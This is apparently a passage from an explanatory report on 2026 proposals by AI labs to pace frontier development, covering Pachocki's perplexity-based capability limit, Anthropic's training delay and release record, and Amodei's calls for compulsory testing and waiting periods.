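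Agreeing on the pace itself has been harder. In October Altman took his staff through three proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may also break competition law, and *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advises the labs on avoiding this.

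On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs stop at a common level of capability until they could monitor their models better. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that one measure he suggested was perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. On its logarithmic scale, where lower is better, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91.

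A limit on perplexity alone would miss a great deal, because companies improve models after this stage of training and test them on different data. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored nearly the same, though they came out almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time. Pachocki wants to combine several measures. Altman said he hoped the field could agree on common limits, but it has not.

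Meanwhile, the labs kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay and two more models on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI released new versions of Astra and Sol that month.

Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check its six-week training delay, because only the company knew the original date. It still believes there was some delay, since Anthropic told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement to them would carry legal risk. But that disclosure listed the delay as a business risk, and Amodei only later presented it as an example to the industry.

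Amodei now wants the law to require precautions that competitors have not adopted. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that his proposals include compulsory testing and speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without human guidance. According to Tech Trenches, he wants each frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. Anthropic itself has adopted a 14-day wait, well short of what he thinks the industry needs.

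If Amodei had not written his September essay, someone else would very likely have made a similar appeal. The July letter had already appeared, and Pachocki had called for voluntary slowdowns on 6 September, six days before the essay. It is less likely that OpenAI would still have let in outside evaluators that autumn, because Altman's pledge was a direct answer to Anthropic's. Amodei therefore seems to have led one major competitor to adopt one practice sooner, in a weaker form than he wanted. There is no good evidence yet that he has slowed any lab but his own.
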